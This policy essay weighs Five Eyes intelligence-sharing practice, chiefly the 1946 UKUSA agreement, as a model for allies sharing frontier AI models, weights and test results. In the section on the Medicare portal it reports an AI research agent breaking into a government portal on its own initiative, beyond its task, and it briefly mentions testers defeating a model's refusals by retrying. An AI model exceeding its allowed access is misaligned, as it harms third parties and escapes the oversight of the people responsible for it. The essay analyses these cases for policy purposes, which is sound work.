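# Five Eyes intelligence sharing as a model for sharing frontier AI among allies

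## What the Five Eyes is and what sharing an AI model can mean

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership among the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its main work is signals intelligence, which is gathered from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. One agency in each country leads that work: the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in the United Kingdom, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) in Canada, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), and the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) in New Zealand.

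The partnership grew out of the Second World War, when the US Army and Navy each developed their own intelligence exchanges with the British and the Dominions, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. On 5 March 1946, Britain and the United States renewed that cooperation for peacetime in a two-party agreement, first called BRUSA and later UKUSA. Britain sponsored the entry of Canada, Australia and New Zealand. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) dates Canada's entry to 1948 and that of the other two to 1956. Members call each other "second parties" and call all other countries, including close allies, "third parties".

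The governments did not disclose the agreement's existence until 2005 and declassified many of its details in 2010, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022). The papers released in 2010 date from 1940 to 1956, so the early partnership is well documented. Evidence of how it has worked since then is patchier and includes official statements, leaks and the recollections of former staff.

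### Three groups with one name

Journalists and politicians use "Five Eyes" for at least three groups from the same five countries. One is the signals partnership just described.

Another consists of the national cyber security agencies, which publish joint advice. On 22 June 2026 six of their leaders signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page warning to business leaders that frontier AI would change both attack and defence within months. Two of the six were American, one signing for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the other for NSA's cyber security directorate. The Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand centres all sit inside their country's signals agency. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* was therefore nearly right to credit the warning to the "signals intelligence agencies",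 but CISA is a civilian body outside the signals partnership. The document is also public advice, so it shows only that the agencies can agree on a text, which is much easier than trusting each other with secrets.

The home affairs, interior and security ministers of the five countries also meet each year at the Five Country Ministerial, which was held in London in September 2025 and in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. The Sydney communiqué, which Australia's Department of Home Affairs published as *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), commits the five to "enabling timely access to frontier models" as part of closer work with industry. It names no model, company or date. The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, and exchanged information about their national AI crisis exercises.

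The same countries also have smaller groups, such as Critical 5, where they compare how they protect infrastructure. The differences between the groups matter because people cite one group's record as evidence that another can be trusted. The signals agencies have exchanged secrets for eighty years, but the public promise about frontier models came from interior ministers, whose meeting produces communiqués. "Five Eyes" without qualification means the intelligence partnership built on UKUSA.

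### Models, weights, and the difference between training and running

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. "General" means that it can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, analysing documents and planning an attack on a network, whereas an older AI system did one. A model is no longer a frontier model as soon as clearly better ones arrive.

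Nearly all of these models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of open models, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves. The weights contain what a model "knows", and no programmer writes them by hand.

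Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with smaller, selected datasets and with rewards for good answers. The experts estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

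Running the finished model is called inference. A user sends a prompt, and the computer passes it through the model's fixed weights to produce an answer. One answer takes very little computing power compared with a training run, though newer "reasoning" models use more per question because they generate long intermediate steps before they reply. A country can therefore use frontier AI heavily without training a model, if somebody runs one for it.

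A model's weights are files that cost a fortune to produce and almost nothing to copy. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Much of the protection around a commercial model lies outside the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes the model, such as GPT-5, from the system that customers use, such as ChatGPT, which adds components such as filters that detect and block harmful requests. Someone with the weights can run the model without those filters. According to the report, once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, users can remove safeguards more easily, and misuse happens out of the developer's sight. Giving a copy to a single trusted ally is a far smaller exposure, but the owner still cannot recall it without the ally's help.

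### Six forms of sharing

"Sharing a model" can mean anything from sending a partner a test report to teaching the partner how to build the next model. The forms below are ordered by how much of the model's capability leaves the owner's control, from least to most.

1. Test results. A tester examines the model, and partner governments learn what it can do and where its safeguards fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body dating from 2023, tests many frontier models before release, and the developers take part voluntarily. Even this lightest form can cause friction. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, relaying Politico, described a request from Washington that the two companies keep new models from AISI until US testers had finished, a request that the administration has since reversed, according to a Telegraph report carried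 in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

2. Outputs. The owner, or a government with access, runs the model and passes on what it produces, such as a translation or a list of flaws in a piece of software. This most resembles the way in which intelligence agencies already send each other finished reports. It can give away more than it appears to. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. The student is a derived model, meaning one that somebody has made from another model, either by training that model further or by training on its outputs. A handful of translated cables would teach a rival developer very little. A large archive of worked solutions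 might teach it a good deal.

3. Hosted access. The recipient sends its own prompts to machines that the owner controls and gets the answers back. Most use of frontier models today takes this form, by governments as well as by everyone else. The volumes can be large: UA.News' *OpenAI gives NATO access to AI models for cyber defense* reports the company's figure of up to 300 billion tokens a month for NATO (a token is a short fragment of text, and the count covers both questions and answers). The owner can see the traffic unless the contract prevents it, and can stop serving the customer at any time.

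4. A model on the partner's soil under its owner's control. The machines stand in the recipient's country, perhaps in a building with accreditation, which is official approval to hold material of a given classification. The owner or its cloud provider still operates them and holds the weights. Australia's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud, which Amazon Web Services is to operate and which should open in 2027, is the kind of facility that could house such a model. Hannah Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026) that accreditation brings data security and staff clearances but leaves control of the computing with the American operator, and that Washington might direct the operator to restrict service. Australian law would offer some defence, though she sees no guarantee that it would prevail.

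5. Weight transfer. The recipient gets its own copy and runs it on machines that it controls. Nobody can then switch the model off from abroad. Merchant treats the physical transfer of closed weights into classified sites as a partial protection against sudden loss of access, and no more than partial, because transferred weights are "a depreciating asset". Each new version needs a new transfer, and a partner that stops receiving them falls further behind every time the frontier moves.

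6. Training methods. The owner explains how it made the model: the data, the code, the recipe for each stage, and the experience of staff who know which approaches failed. A recipient with this knowledge and enough chips could build successors of its own. The second condition is the hard one. Merchant reports that the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, so for most allies this form is worth less in practice than its place at the end of the list suggests.

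An arrangement can combine several of these forms of sharing. AISI needs access to a model before it can write a test report, so a partner that only reads the report depends on another that has more access.

### Why the Five Eyes comes up, and what would count as success

Private American companies own most frontier models. Merchant says that every model at the true frontier comes from the United States and that Chinese models trail by months. She also argues that allies cannot realistically end their dependence by building their own. France and Canada have backed national developers, Mistral and Cohere, but she says both firms are falling further behind the frontier and turning to business customers. She expects that even if Australia spent the A$5 billion that some Australian advocates of domestic AI propose, the resulting model would be too weak to replace the ones it might lose access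 to.

Allied governments therefore want to use somebody else's model on terms they can depend on, and they have to seek those terms from both the companies and the US government. The companies decide whom to serve, at what price and with which restrictions. Britain has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Australia has one with Anthropic. The US government can overrule the companies, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. This situation has no exact equivalent in the signals partnership, where a state agency supplies secrets on behalf of the government that promised to share them. Frontier models belong to businesses with investors and competitors, so a government that promises its allies access to one is promising something it does not own.

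The Five Eyes comes up in this debate as the standing example of states that have long trusted each other with secrets. An essay in Engelsberg Ideas' *Five Eyes* calls it the most effective liaison partnership ever between national intelligence agencies. The Australian senator Raff Ciccone, in *Australia must jump into the AI capability arms race*, cites the trust built there as a reason for Australia to be "in the tent" if Washington restricts frontier models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, has said that the administration should not have withheld Anthropic's Mythos model from Five Eyes partners, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Merchant argues that the partnership supplies "trust infrastructure" that technical spending cannot replace, particularly for joint testing of models on classified questions.

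Ciccone and Merchant are arguing for Australian access, and the trust they describe may be real without extending to a commercial product. Whether it extends depends largely on why the partnership lasted. If the cause was trust, built up over decades among people who worked together, there is some hope of extending it to a new kind of secret. But the Engelsberg essay also points to mutual gain, because together the agencies cover more languages and more material than any one country could alone. Merchant likewise writes that a signed agreement is only as durable as the interest sustaining it, and she wants Australia to acquire things that the United States would miss, such as processed gallium and sites for data centres. If mutual gain is what sustains the partnership, an ally that only uses American models has less secure access to them than to American intercepts, to which it contributes.

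The useful question is which particular Five Eyes practices would still work if allies shared an AI model instead of intelligence. A practice carries over if it protects the model's owner, serves the recipient and keeps working during a dispute.

Protecting the owner means keeping the weights from leaking to an adversary or a competitor, and stopping the partner from passing the model on or secretly training a derived model from it. The owner here is both the company, which may care most about rivals copying its product, and the US government, which may care most about hostile states using it.

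Serving the recipient means letting it use the model for the work it needs done, including work on classified material, and giving it new versions as they come out. Merchant sets a high standard for Australia, asking for the same capability that Americans have at home and for the US to reliably provide computing on Australian soil for sensitive work. A partner that mainly wants to find flaws in its own networks might need less.

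A sharing arrangement survives a dispute if, when the governments quarrel about something else, access continues or ends in a way both sides agreed beforehand. The technology deal between the United States and the United Kingdom does badly here because, by Merchant's account, it depends on progress in unrelated trade matters, which lets the United States suspend it as a punishment.

These demands conflict, and a practice that worked well for paper may meet one of them and fail the rest. For example, a partner's promise to return or destroy shared material on request is reasonable protection for the owner of a numbered document. It protects the owner of model weights much less, because it is hard to prove that every copy of a file has been deleted. It also gives the recipient no assurance that the request will not come in the middle of a crisis.

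## Writing the founding agreement: the UKUSA text of 1946

British and American codebreakers had been trading secrets for about five years when their governments signed the agreement of 5 March 1946. The declassified minutes of the negotiations record what each side asked for and refused, so they are good evidence on whether the partnership depended on trust, mutual gain or the agreement itself.

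### Cooperation before the agreement

In early 1941, before the United States entered the war, an American team visited Britain's codebreakers. It went home without an Enigma, the German cipher machine. But one member, Prescott Currier, recalled that "there was never any question that anyone was holding anything from us", according to the trade outlet ClearanceJobs. The British may have held back more than he noticed.

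Written agreements followed. Ralph Erskine, an authority on Britain's wartime codebreaking, credits the Holden Agreement of October 1942 with establishing the special signals relationship. The first of the two agreements called BRUSA came in 1943. ClearanceJobs dates it to March, but the two 1943 texts in the NSA release are dated 10 and 23 June, so June is the safer date. The British code and cipher school's agreement of 10 June with the US War Department covered certain "Special Intelligence", and its agreement of 23 June with the US Army covered communication intelligence generally. According to a list of the same papers at The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, the partners set up a BRUSA communications circuit in 1944 and made separate agreements on German and Japanese work.

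By the end of the war the two services also relied on much unwritten custom, which had sometimes failed. The Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945), which coordinated the American services, discussed the failures with British visitors on 15 October 1945. Two American wartime agencies, the Office of Strategic Services and the Office of War Information, had obtained ULTRA (the codename for intelligence from broken enemy ciphers) in London through British channels. General Clayton Bissell blamed this mostly on American disorganisation. Two naval captains wanted formal written agreements to replace the tacit ones. The 1946 text therefore served partly to fix weaknesses in a partnership that already worked.

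### What each side asked for

Sir Edward Travis, who led the British delegation, proposed a "partnership" in which each side would have access to the other's work in every branch and on every task. He would allow exceptions for purely "domestic" problems, such as American concerns in the Philippines, but only if both sides agreed. Bissell wanted few exceptions because they might cause suspicion. He and Travis agreed that the arrangement should last only as long as it benefited both countries.

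The American position had hardened by 1 November, when the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945) went through a draft paragraph by paragraph with the same visitors. Travis said that he had authority to arrange "100%" collaboration and that exceptions would breed suspicion and make the work less efficient. Despite years of close wartime work with the British, Rear Admiral Joseph Redman, who chaired the meeting, answered that they could not expect complete exchange in all operations. Travis gave way, subject to approval from London.

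### The clauses

The wording discussed here comes from the draft of autumn 1945 and a revision of October 1956. The revision survives in the same file as the London Signal Intelligence Board's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955). The revisers kept their changes to "the minimum practicable", so the two versions together are a close guide to the signed agreement.

Two intelligence boards made the agreement. The American board represented the State, War and Navy Departments, and the British board represented the Foreign Office and the service ministries. Each also committed any other signals authority of its country "which may function", a phrase that covered agencies that did not yet exist. President Truman set up NSA in 1952, which was one reason the two sides revised the agreement in 1956. They preferred amending it to negotiating a new one.

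The agreement covered communications intelligence, plus "collateral" material from other sources that would help technicians intercept or break messages. An early draft limited the collateral to material "necessary" for technical purposes. General Preston Corderman had the word changed to "applicable" because he expected technicians in different agencies to disagree about what was necessary.

**Products.** The main clause provided for exchange of the products of six operations on foreign communications:

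1. collection of traffic, meaning the intercepted messages themselves
2. acquisition of communications documents and equipment, such as codebooks and cipher machines
3. traffic analysis, which draws conclusions from the pattern of messages without reading them
4. cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes and ciphers
5. decryption and translation
6. acquisition of information about foreign communications organisations, including their practices, procedures and equipment

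Exchange was unrestricted by default. A party that wanted to exclude work had to request it and get the other party's agreement, and both said they intended to keep exclusions to "the absolute minimum". Corderman suggested that notifying the other side should be enough, since agreement might not always be possible. Colonel Thomas Ervin preferred to require agreement because it would push the parties to settle their differences, and his view prevailed. The meeting also considered three arrangements of these clauses and chose the one by the British drafter, F. H. Hinsley, who had ordered the paragraphs to stress unrestricted exchange.

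When the papers came out in 2010, the Associated Press' *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* highlighted a pledge to supply material "without request and as a matter of routine". This matters a great deal in secret work, where a partner often does not know that material exists and so cannot ask for it.

**Methods and techniques.** The parties also agreed to exchange information about their methods, but either could withhold it without the other's agreement "when its special interests so require". Captain J. N. Wenger of the US Navy had argued that withholding methods should not require mutual agreement, particularly when they concerned problems on which nobody was currently producing intelligence. The American services were more willing to share the messages they had read than the methods they had used to read them. Under the 1956 text, a party that withheld a method had to notify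 the other and provide a description that it judged sufficient to convey the method's significance.

One clause of the draft restricted dealings with outsiders and forbade either side to reveal the agreement's existence to any third party "whatever". By 1956 the parties could disclose its existence if both agreed. Each board also promised to deal with the other country's agencies only through the other board or with its approval, which closed the kind of side channel through which information had leaked in wartime London.

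Neither side could give the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially without the other's consent in each case. Commodore Thomas Inglis had worried in October 1945 that ULTRA might reach British business through government channels. Travis replied that the Americans were protected by their freedom to end the agreement.

Either party could end the whole agreement at any time by giving notice, if it thought its interests "best served by such action". The clause set no minimum notice period. The agreement did not provide for a court or arbitrator, so a party with a grievance could complain, retaliate or leave.

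### Boards, appendices and secrecy

Neither legislature voted on the agreement. Its nearest category in American law is the sole executive agreement, which rests on the President's own constitutional authority. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) places two later agreements in that category, one with Britain on protecting classified information and one with Australia on the Pine Gap base.

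This form was quick to negotiate, and the two sides signed less than five months after the October meeting. The negotiators saved time by putting the detail in appendices, though they disagreed about when to write them. Wenger wanted the most important ones ready before anyone signed, because the main text was too general to guide technical staff. Hinsley thought this would delay the agreement by many months. Those at the meeting sided with Hinsley, but officials began the appendices at once. The NSA release includes a set of security and dissemination rules dated 26 February 1946, a week before the signing.

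Revision then became routine. The partners held a technical conference within days of signing. An official *Tabular Comparison of 1946 and 1948 Appendices* sets the original appendices beside their replacements. In May 1955 the boards allowed the directors of NSA and GCHQ to jointly change seven of the appendices without board approval, so long as the changes stayed within "the spirit and intent" of existing policy. The directors put a revised appendix on codebreaking into effect immediately, for example, but told staff to keep the old one until the boards formally agreed. The text proposed in October 1956 made this division permanent, with the boards keeping policy and the directors settling technical matters, mostly through the letters and signals they already exchanged. The officials who drafted it did not want to "over-formalise" the technical side.

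It is harder to say whether this form also protected the partnership from politics. The partnership outlasted many changes of government, but most legislators could not attack an agreement they did not know about. The negotiators saw legislators as a risk. At the October meeting, an American naval officer explained to the British how the Navy was trying to protect its sources while giving ULTRA material to the lawyer for Congress's inquiry into Pearl Harbor.

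This freedom of action left the public with little legal protection, since a citizen whose messages passed between the partners had no published rule to invoke and a court had little to apply. The signed agreement stayed closed until 25 June 2010, according to the catalogue entry for The National Archives' *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946). For much of that time, NSA, the main American agency, had no public legal basis of its own. The Church Committee, the Senate inquiry of the 1970s into US intelligence, found that NSA had no statutory charter and worked under executive directives. NSA's general counsel told the committee that no existing statute controlled, limited or defined its signals intelligence work.

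In a July 2017 briefing, seven years after the 2010 releases, the campaign group Privacy International (2017) complained that the current scope, safeguards and oversight of British-American sharing were still not public. Its lawsuit in the United States then produced appendices from 1956 to 1961, which extended the public record by a few years. The appendices were useful because they could easily be revised, so the published ones are a poor guide to current practice.

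### Why the partnership lasted

NSA describes the bonds between the partners as "forged in the heat of a world war" and strengthened by decades of trust and teamwork. NSA is not a neutral source on its own alliance, but the war does explain why the two services knew each other's abilities in 1945. It explains less about what followed, since the officers who refused Travis the 100% he wanted had been through the same war.

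A common enemy is a better explanation for why the partnership lasted, though Germany and Japan had already surrendered when the talks began. History News Network's *Details of secret US-UK 'spying pact' released* places the agreement in the emerging Cold War with the Soviet Union. The Soviet threat probably gave both governments a strong reason to continue for the next four decades. But the partnership continued after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so that threat cannot be the whole explanation.

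Some of the record suggests that Britain depended on American resources. Travis asked for more than the Americans would give, and his service was short of people because many of its best technical staff were still overseas. But the British also won several points in the 1945 talks, including a requirement that both sides agree to any exclusions and a veto over American dealings with the signals agencies of most of the Dominions. They also had something to trade, since Bissell asked about British colonies and mandates that might serve as bases for interception. The relationship looks like an exchange between unequal partners who both expected to gain.

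Habits of working together then made the agreement harder to leave. The 1956 papers provide for exclusive communication lines between the agencies, with common cipher systems. Each side would also keep liaison officers in the other country, normally free to enter the areas where staff produced intelligence. A government that left would have lost its partner's material and had to rebuild much of its own system.

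The partnership has lasted mostly because of mutual gain and habit. The agreement did not create the trust between the two sides, and its termination clause meant it could not hold either against its will. It still made a difference to daily work, because it gave staff who had never met people like Travis or Redman a rule to follow, and because it required a partner to say when it was withholding something, or at least to intend to keep such cases rare. For model sharing, this is an argument for starting with joint technical work, such as testing, and writing general rules once the people involved know what they need from each other.

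### Matching clauses for a shared model

Unrestricted exchange could work for governments' own test results, testing methods and reports of attacks on models. It would still need care, because developers submit models to AISI voluntarily and might stop if every result automatically went abroad.

The default of unrestricted exchange does not work for the models themselves, because no board controls frontier models as the boards of 1946 controlled the intelligence they promised to share. Redman could tell Travis that his board was in a position to control all distribution of ULTRA through American channels, and Travis could say much the same for London. If Washington promised Britain unrestricted exchange of American models, a developer could still decline to supply its weights, and Washington would need Britain's agreement to exclude them. Without that agreement, the developer's decision would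 put the United States in breach. If Britain agreed every time, the exclusions would soon cover most of the valuable models.

Developers also have more to lose by sharing than intelligence agencies do. An agency that passes on a decoded message still has the message and loses no income, whereas a developer that hands over weights may lose a paying customer and risks a competitor obtaining them. The methods clause would work even less well, because training methods are among a developer's most valuable trade secrets and it would withhold them nearly every time on the grounds of its "special interests".

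The older papers contain rules for private property. An appendix in the 1956 revision covers handing over a "device or apparatus", which is closer to a copy of the weights than any intercepted message. The agencies were to settle in each case whether the transfer was a gift, loan, sale, rental or something else. If the supplying agency had the right to use an invention without paying royalties, the recipient might still have to pay them. The 1961 British-American agreement on classified information, which Privacy International obtained through its lawsuit, adds a promise to respect "private rights, such as patents, copyrights, or trade secrets". Both rules protect an owner after its property has reached a government, but neither gives that government the right to pass on property it does not hold.

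A government would first have to acquire that right. It could buy a licence that extends to named allies, make allied access a condition of its own large contracts, or pass a law that compels developers to supply it. Licences and contracts seem more realistic, but they expire and they can miss new versions. Legislation would bring in Congress, which the UKUSA negotiators managed to avoid. An outline that takes these limits into account might look like this:

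| Subject | UKUSA rule | Outline clause for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Intelligence boards sign for all their country's signals authorities | Governments sign for every department that can grant or stop access, including export control; developers sign linked supply contracts |
| Government material | Unrestricted exchange unless both agree to an exclusion | Same rule for test results, testing methods and attack reports, subject to promises made to developers |
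| Company models | No equivalent | Governments provide the form of access that an appendix lists for each model, within the developer's licence |
| Methods | Exchange, but either side may withhold on notice | Developers keep training methods; governments disclose known flaws, or notify the partner that they are withholding something |
| Private rights | Royalties and, from 1961, respect for trade secrets | Recipients pay agreed fees and train no derived model without the developer's written consent |
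| Commercial use | None without the other side's consent | Recipients give no technical information or bulk outputs to the developer's competitors |
| Secrecy | Existence of the agreement is secret | Governments publish the main text and keep sensitive technical appendices secret |
| Revision | Agency directors change technical appendices | Officials change technical appendices; changes to access or ownership rights need ministers and developers |
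| Termination | Either side, at any time, on notice | Either government, after a fixed notice period that also binds the supply contracts |

The clause on parties would be hard to negotiate, because export control officials rarely want to give up the power to act suddenly. It is also essential, since a promise from an intelligence agency alone could not have prevented a decision like the June 2026 order that made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals.

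The appendix of models needs an updating rule, or it will soon list only old models. The drafters could follow the 1946 agreement in putting the burden on whoever wants to refuse. A new version would join the list automatically unless the developer or its government objected by a set date. An objector would have to describe what the partner was missing, as the 1956 text required for withheld methods. Developers would probably accept this rule only for hosted access. If one objected, the partner would at least learn that its access had fallen behind, and roughly by how much, before it had to rely on the older model.

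## Deciding what to share: reports, model access or weights

An agreement can leave the form of access for each model to an appendix, but someone still has to choose it. The Five Eyes is most useful as a guide to sharing finished reports, which its agencies have exchanged since the 1940s. A model differs from a report in what it gives the recipient, how far the owner can edit it, what a leak exposes, who can alter it and whether it can act on its own. These differences don't rule out sharing, and some are smaller than they first appear.

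### What a copy of the weights gives away

An intelligence report gives an ally specific information, while model weights give it an ability. If GCHQ reports that a foreign submarine has left port, the reader in Canberra learns about that submarine but gets no better at finding the next one. An officer can check what a report gives away by reading it before it goes out. The owner of a model cannot do this with weights, because the recipient can ask the model questions that neither side had thought of at the time of the transfer.

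An agency can also rewrite a report to conceal how it knows something, for instance by making a date vague or cutting a detail that only one source could have supplied. A copy of a model's weights, however, does everything the original does. A developer could prepare a weaker version first, by choosing a smaller model or training the model to refuse certain requests, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that anyone with the weights can often reverse such training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. In one respect, weights do conceal their origins better than many reports, because they reveal the model's size and structure but little about how it was developed. A recipient can therefore run the model without knowing how to make its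 successor.

A leaked report usually exposes one matter and, at worst, the source behind it. An enemy who learns from the leak that its cipher has been broken will change the cipher, so the agency can lose that source. Leaked weights give the thief everything the model can do, for any purpose. The thief can also search the weights at leisure for prompts that mislead the model, then try those prompts on every agency that still runs it. The owner can still use the model but loses its lead.

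Owners worry that a recipient who can alter a model could strip out its safeguards or train a derived model, but the ability to alter it is also much of what attracts recipients. AISI's list of the benefits of open weights includes private hosting with no data going back to the developer, adaptation to particular tasks, a stable base that the provider cannot change or withdraw, and some kinds of safety research that need the weights. If an ally has only hosted access, the owner can alter the model overnight. A defence ministry that had spent months checking a model for one classified task might not learn of an update until the answers changed.

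### A model that acts: the Medicare portal

A report has no effect until somebody reads it, but an AI agent, which is a model with software that lets it browse and write and run code, can take actions that nobody asked for. The Australian government saw an example of this in 2026.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of government messages to reconstruct what happened after OpenAI set an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June (18 June in American accounts), it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent made the server run instructions it sent through the public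 reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company was reviewing its training incidents after news that its agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew, using an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the message the following afternoon. ASD learned of the breach on 15 September,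 and the prime minister's office on 19 September.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public in New York on 23 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes his "extreme concern" and his complaint about the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. ASD (2026) had warned of the general danger on 11 August, describing an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without its user's approval and removed another customer from a waiting list. OpenAI had its record of the Medicare breach by the next day, but ASD did not learn of the breach for another five weeks.

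Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company has since begun monitoring models in training as they run and notifying victims before it fully understands an incident. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

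If anything, the case is evidence that an ally can be harmed by a frontier model it has no access to. It is not evidence that sharing puts a partner at risk, because nobody had shared this model with Australia. The case better illustrates why it matters who keeps the logs. OpenAI found the breach by searching its own records, which was expensive. Information Age puts the cost of the company's wider review at more than US$500,000 a day, with around 7,000 specialised chips processing some 50 petabytes of data. The owner normally has those records when access is hosted, but the recipient has them after a weight transfer. If a transferred model broke into a third country's ministry, its developer would depend on the recipient to notice the breach and report it.

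A sharing agreement should therefore require whoever runs the model to keep logs of what its agents do, and to report an incident to a named contact who is on duty at all hours. A 48-hour deadline for reporting whatever facts are available looks realistic, because OpenAI has already met it once. The named contact matters as much as the deadline, since OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours.

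### Codebreakers shared methods too

Someone who has worked in signals intelligence might object to comparing weights with reports, because the UKUSA partners promised each other much more than reports. Their agreement covered foreign codebooks and cipher machines, its methods clause covered techniques, and a later appendix set terms for handing over apparatus. A codebreaking machine gives its owner a capability. The owner cannot remove the secret and still have a working machine, a leak can ruin every use of it, and a partner can take it apart and improve it. On this view, weights are a larger and more general example of something the partners agreed long ago to exchange, and differ from it only in degree.

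The objection is mostly right about the first four differences. The Five Eyes rules on methods and apparatus are therefore a better starting point for sharing weights, because under them the partners could withhold things or settle terms case by case. The rule of unrestricted exchange applied to products and is a poor guide. The objection is weaker as a historical claim, because the released agreements set out what the partners could share but leave it largely unclear which machines and techniques they actually shared.

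Sharing model weights differs in degree from sharing a codebreaking machine, and the difference can be large enough to change the decision. A machine built to break one cipher is of little use against another, and its target can make it useless by changing the cipher system. A general model can translate, write software and attack a network, and no single adversary can make it useless by changing a procedure. Weights are also easier to copy, since this takes only a storage device rather than the parts and workshop needed to copy a machine.

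Of the differences between shared intelligence and frontier AI, AI's capacity to act is the hardest to dismiss. Agencies also use tools that act, such as software planted in a target's network, but an operator chooses the target. When OpenAI's staff asked an agent to research medical spending, it resorted to a break-in on its own.

### How quickly a model loses its value

How much an owner should worry about a leak depends partly on how long the weights stay valuable. One rough measure is how long it takes for an equally capable model to become free to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch compares models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.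 The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

This estimate is rough, as the scores of individual models show. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier, scores 153.5. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the scores of most of the leading closed models of that spring. Epoch earlier estimated the average lag at three months, and the difference between three and four months is too small to establish a trend.

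Taken at face value, the figure means that a hostile state that stole the weights of a newly released model would gain about four months, because after that it could have downloaded something comparable. Some intelligence needs protection for far longer. A human source may be in danger for life, and the two governments kept the UKUSA agreement classified for 64 years. In this respect a model is easier to share, because the arrangements protecting it have to hold for a much shorter time.

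Four months is probably too low for planning, though. On hacking tasks, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of visual reasoning on photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models*, which compares private tests with public ones, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. That would turn four months into nearly eight, but the analysis also warns that open models may look worse than they are if outside companies host them badly. A thief who took an unreleased model would also start further ahead than any comparison of release dates implies.

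Open models may lag further behind on the hardest cyber tasks. In April 2026, AISI measured some of its largest jumps ever on these tasks, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it cautions that the past lag does not predict how soon open models will repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes it as the new leader among open models but still well behind the best American ones at exploiting software flaws. A planner might reasonably assume a lag of four to eight months for general work and longer for offensive cyber.

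A model can also lose value to its owner while remaining dangerous. The owner's advantage shrinks as others catch up, but a model that can find holes in a power company's software in January can still find them in December unless defenders have repaired them. AISI therefore treats the lag as time to prepare.

Merchant warns that transferred weights lose value, and the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how fast. If a quarrel lasted most of a year, an ally's copy might end up no better than an open model it could download for free. The copy could still be worth having, because the highest-scoring open models in Epoch's data are Chinese and many allied governments would hesitate to run one on a classified network.

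### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar decision with Britain in 1946, when it continued to share intelligence under the UKUSA agreement but ended atomic sharing through the McMahon Act. British scientists had worked with Americans on the wartime bomb, much as British codebreakers had worked with their American counterparts. Trust alone cannot explain the difference, since both partnerships involved the same countries and grew out of the same war. Part of the reason is probably that intelligence sharing provided information, while atomic sharing provided a capability. It may also have mattered that Congress legislated on atomic energy but never voted on UKUSA.

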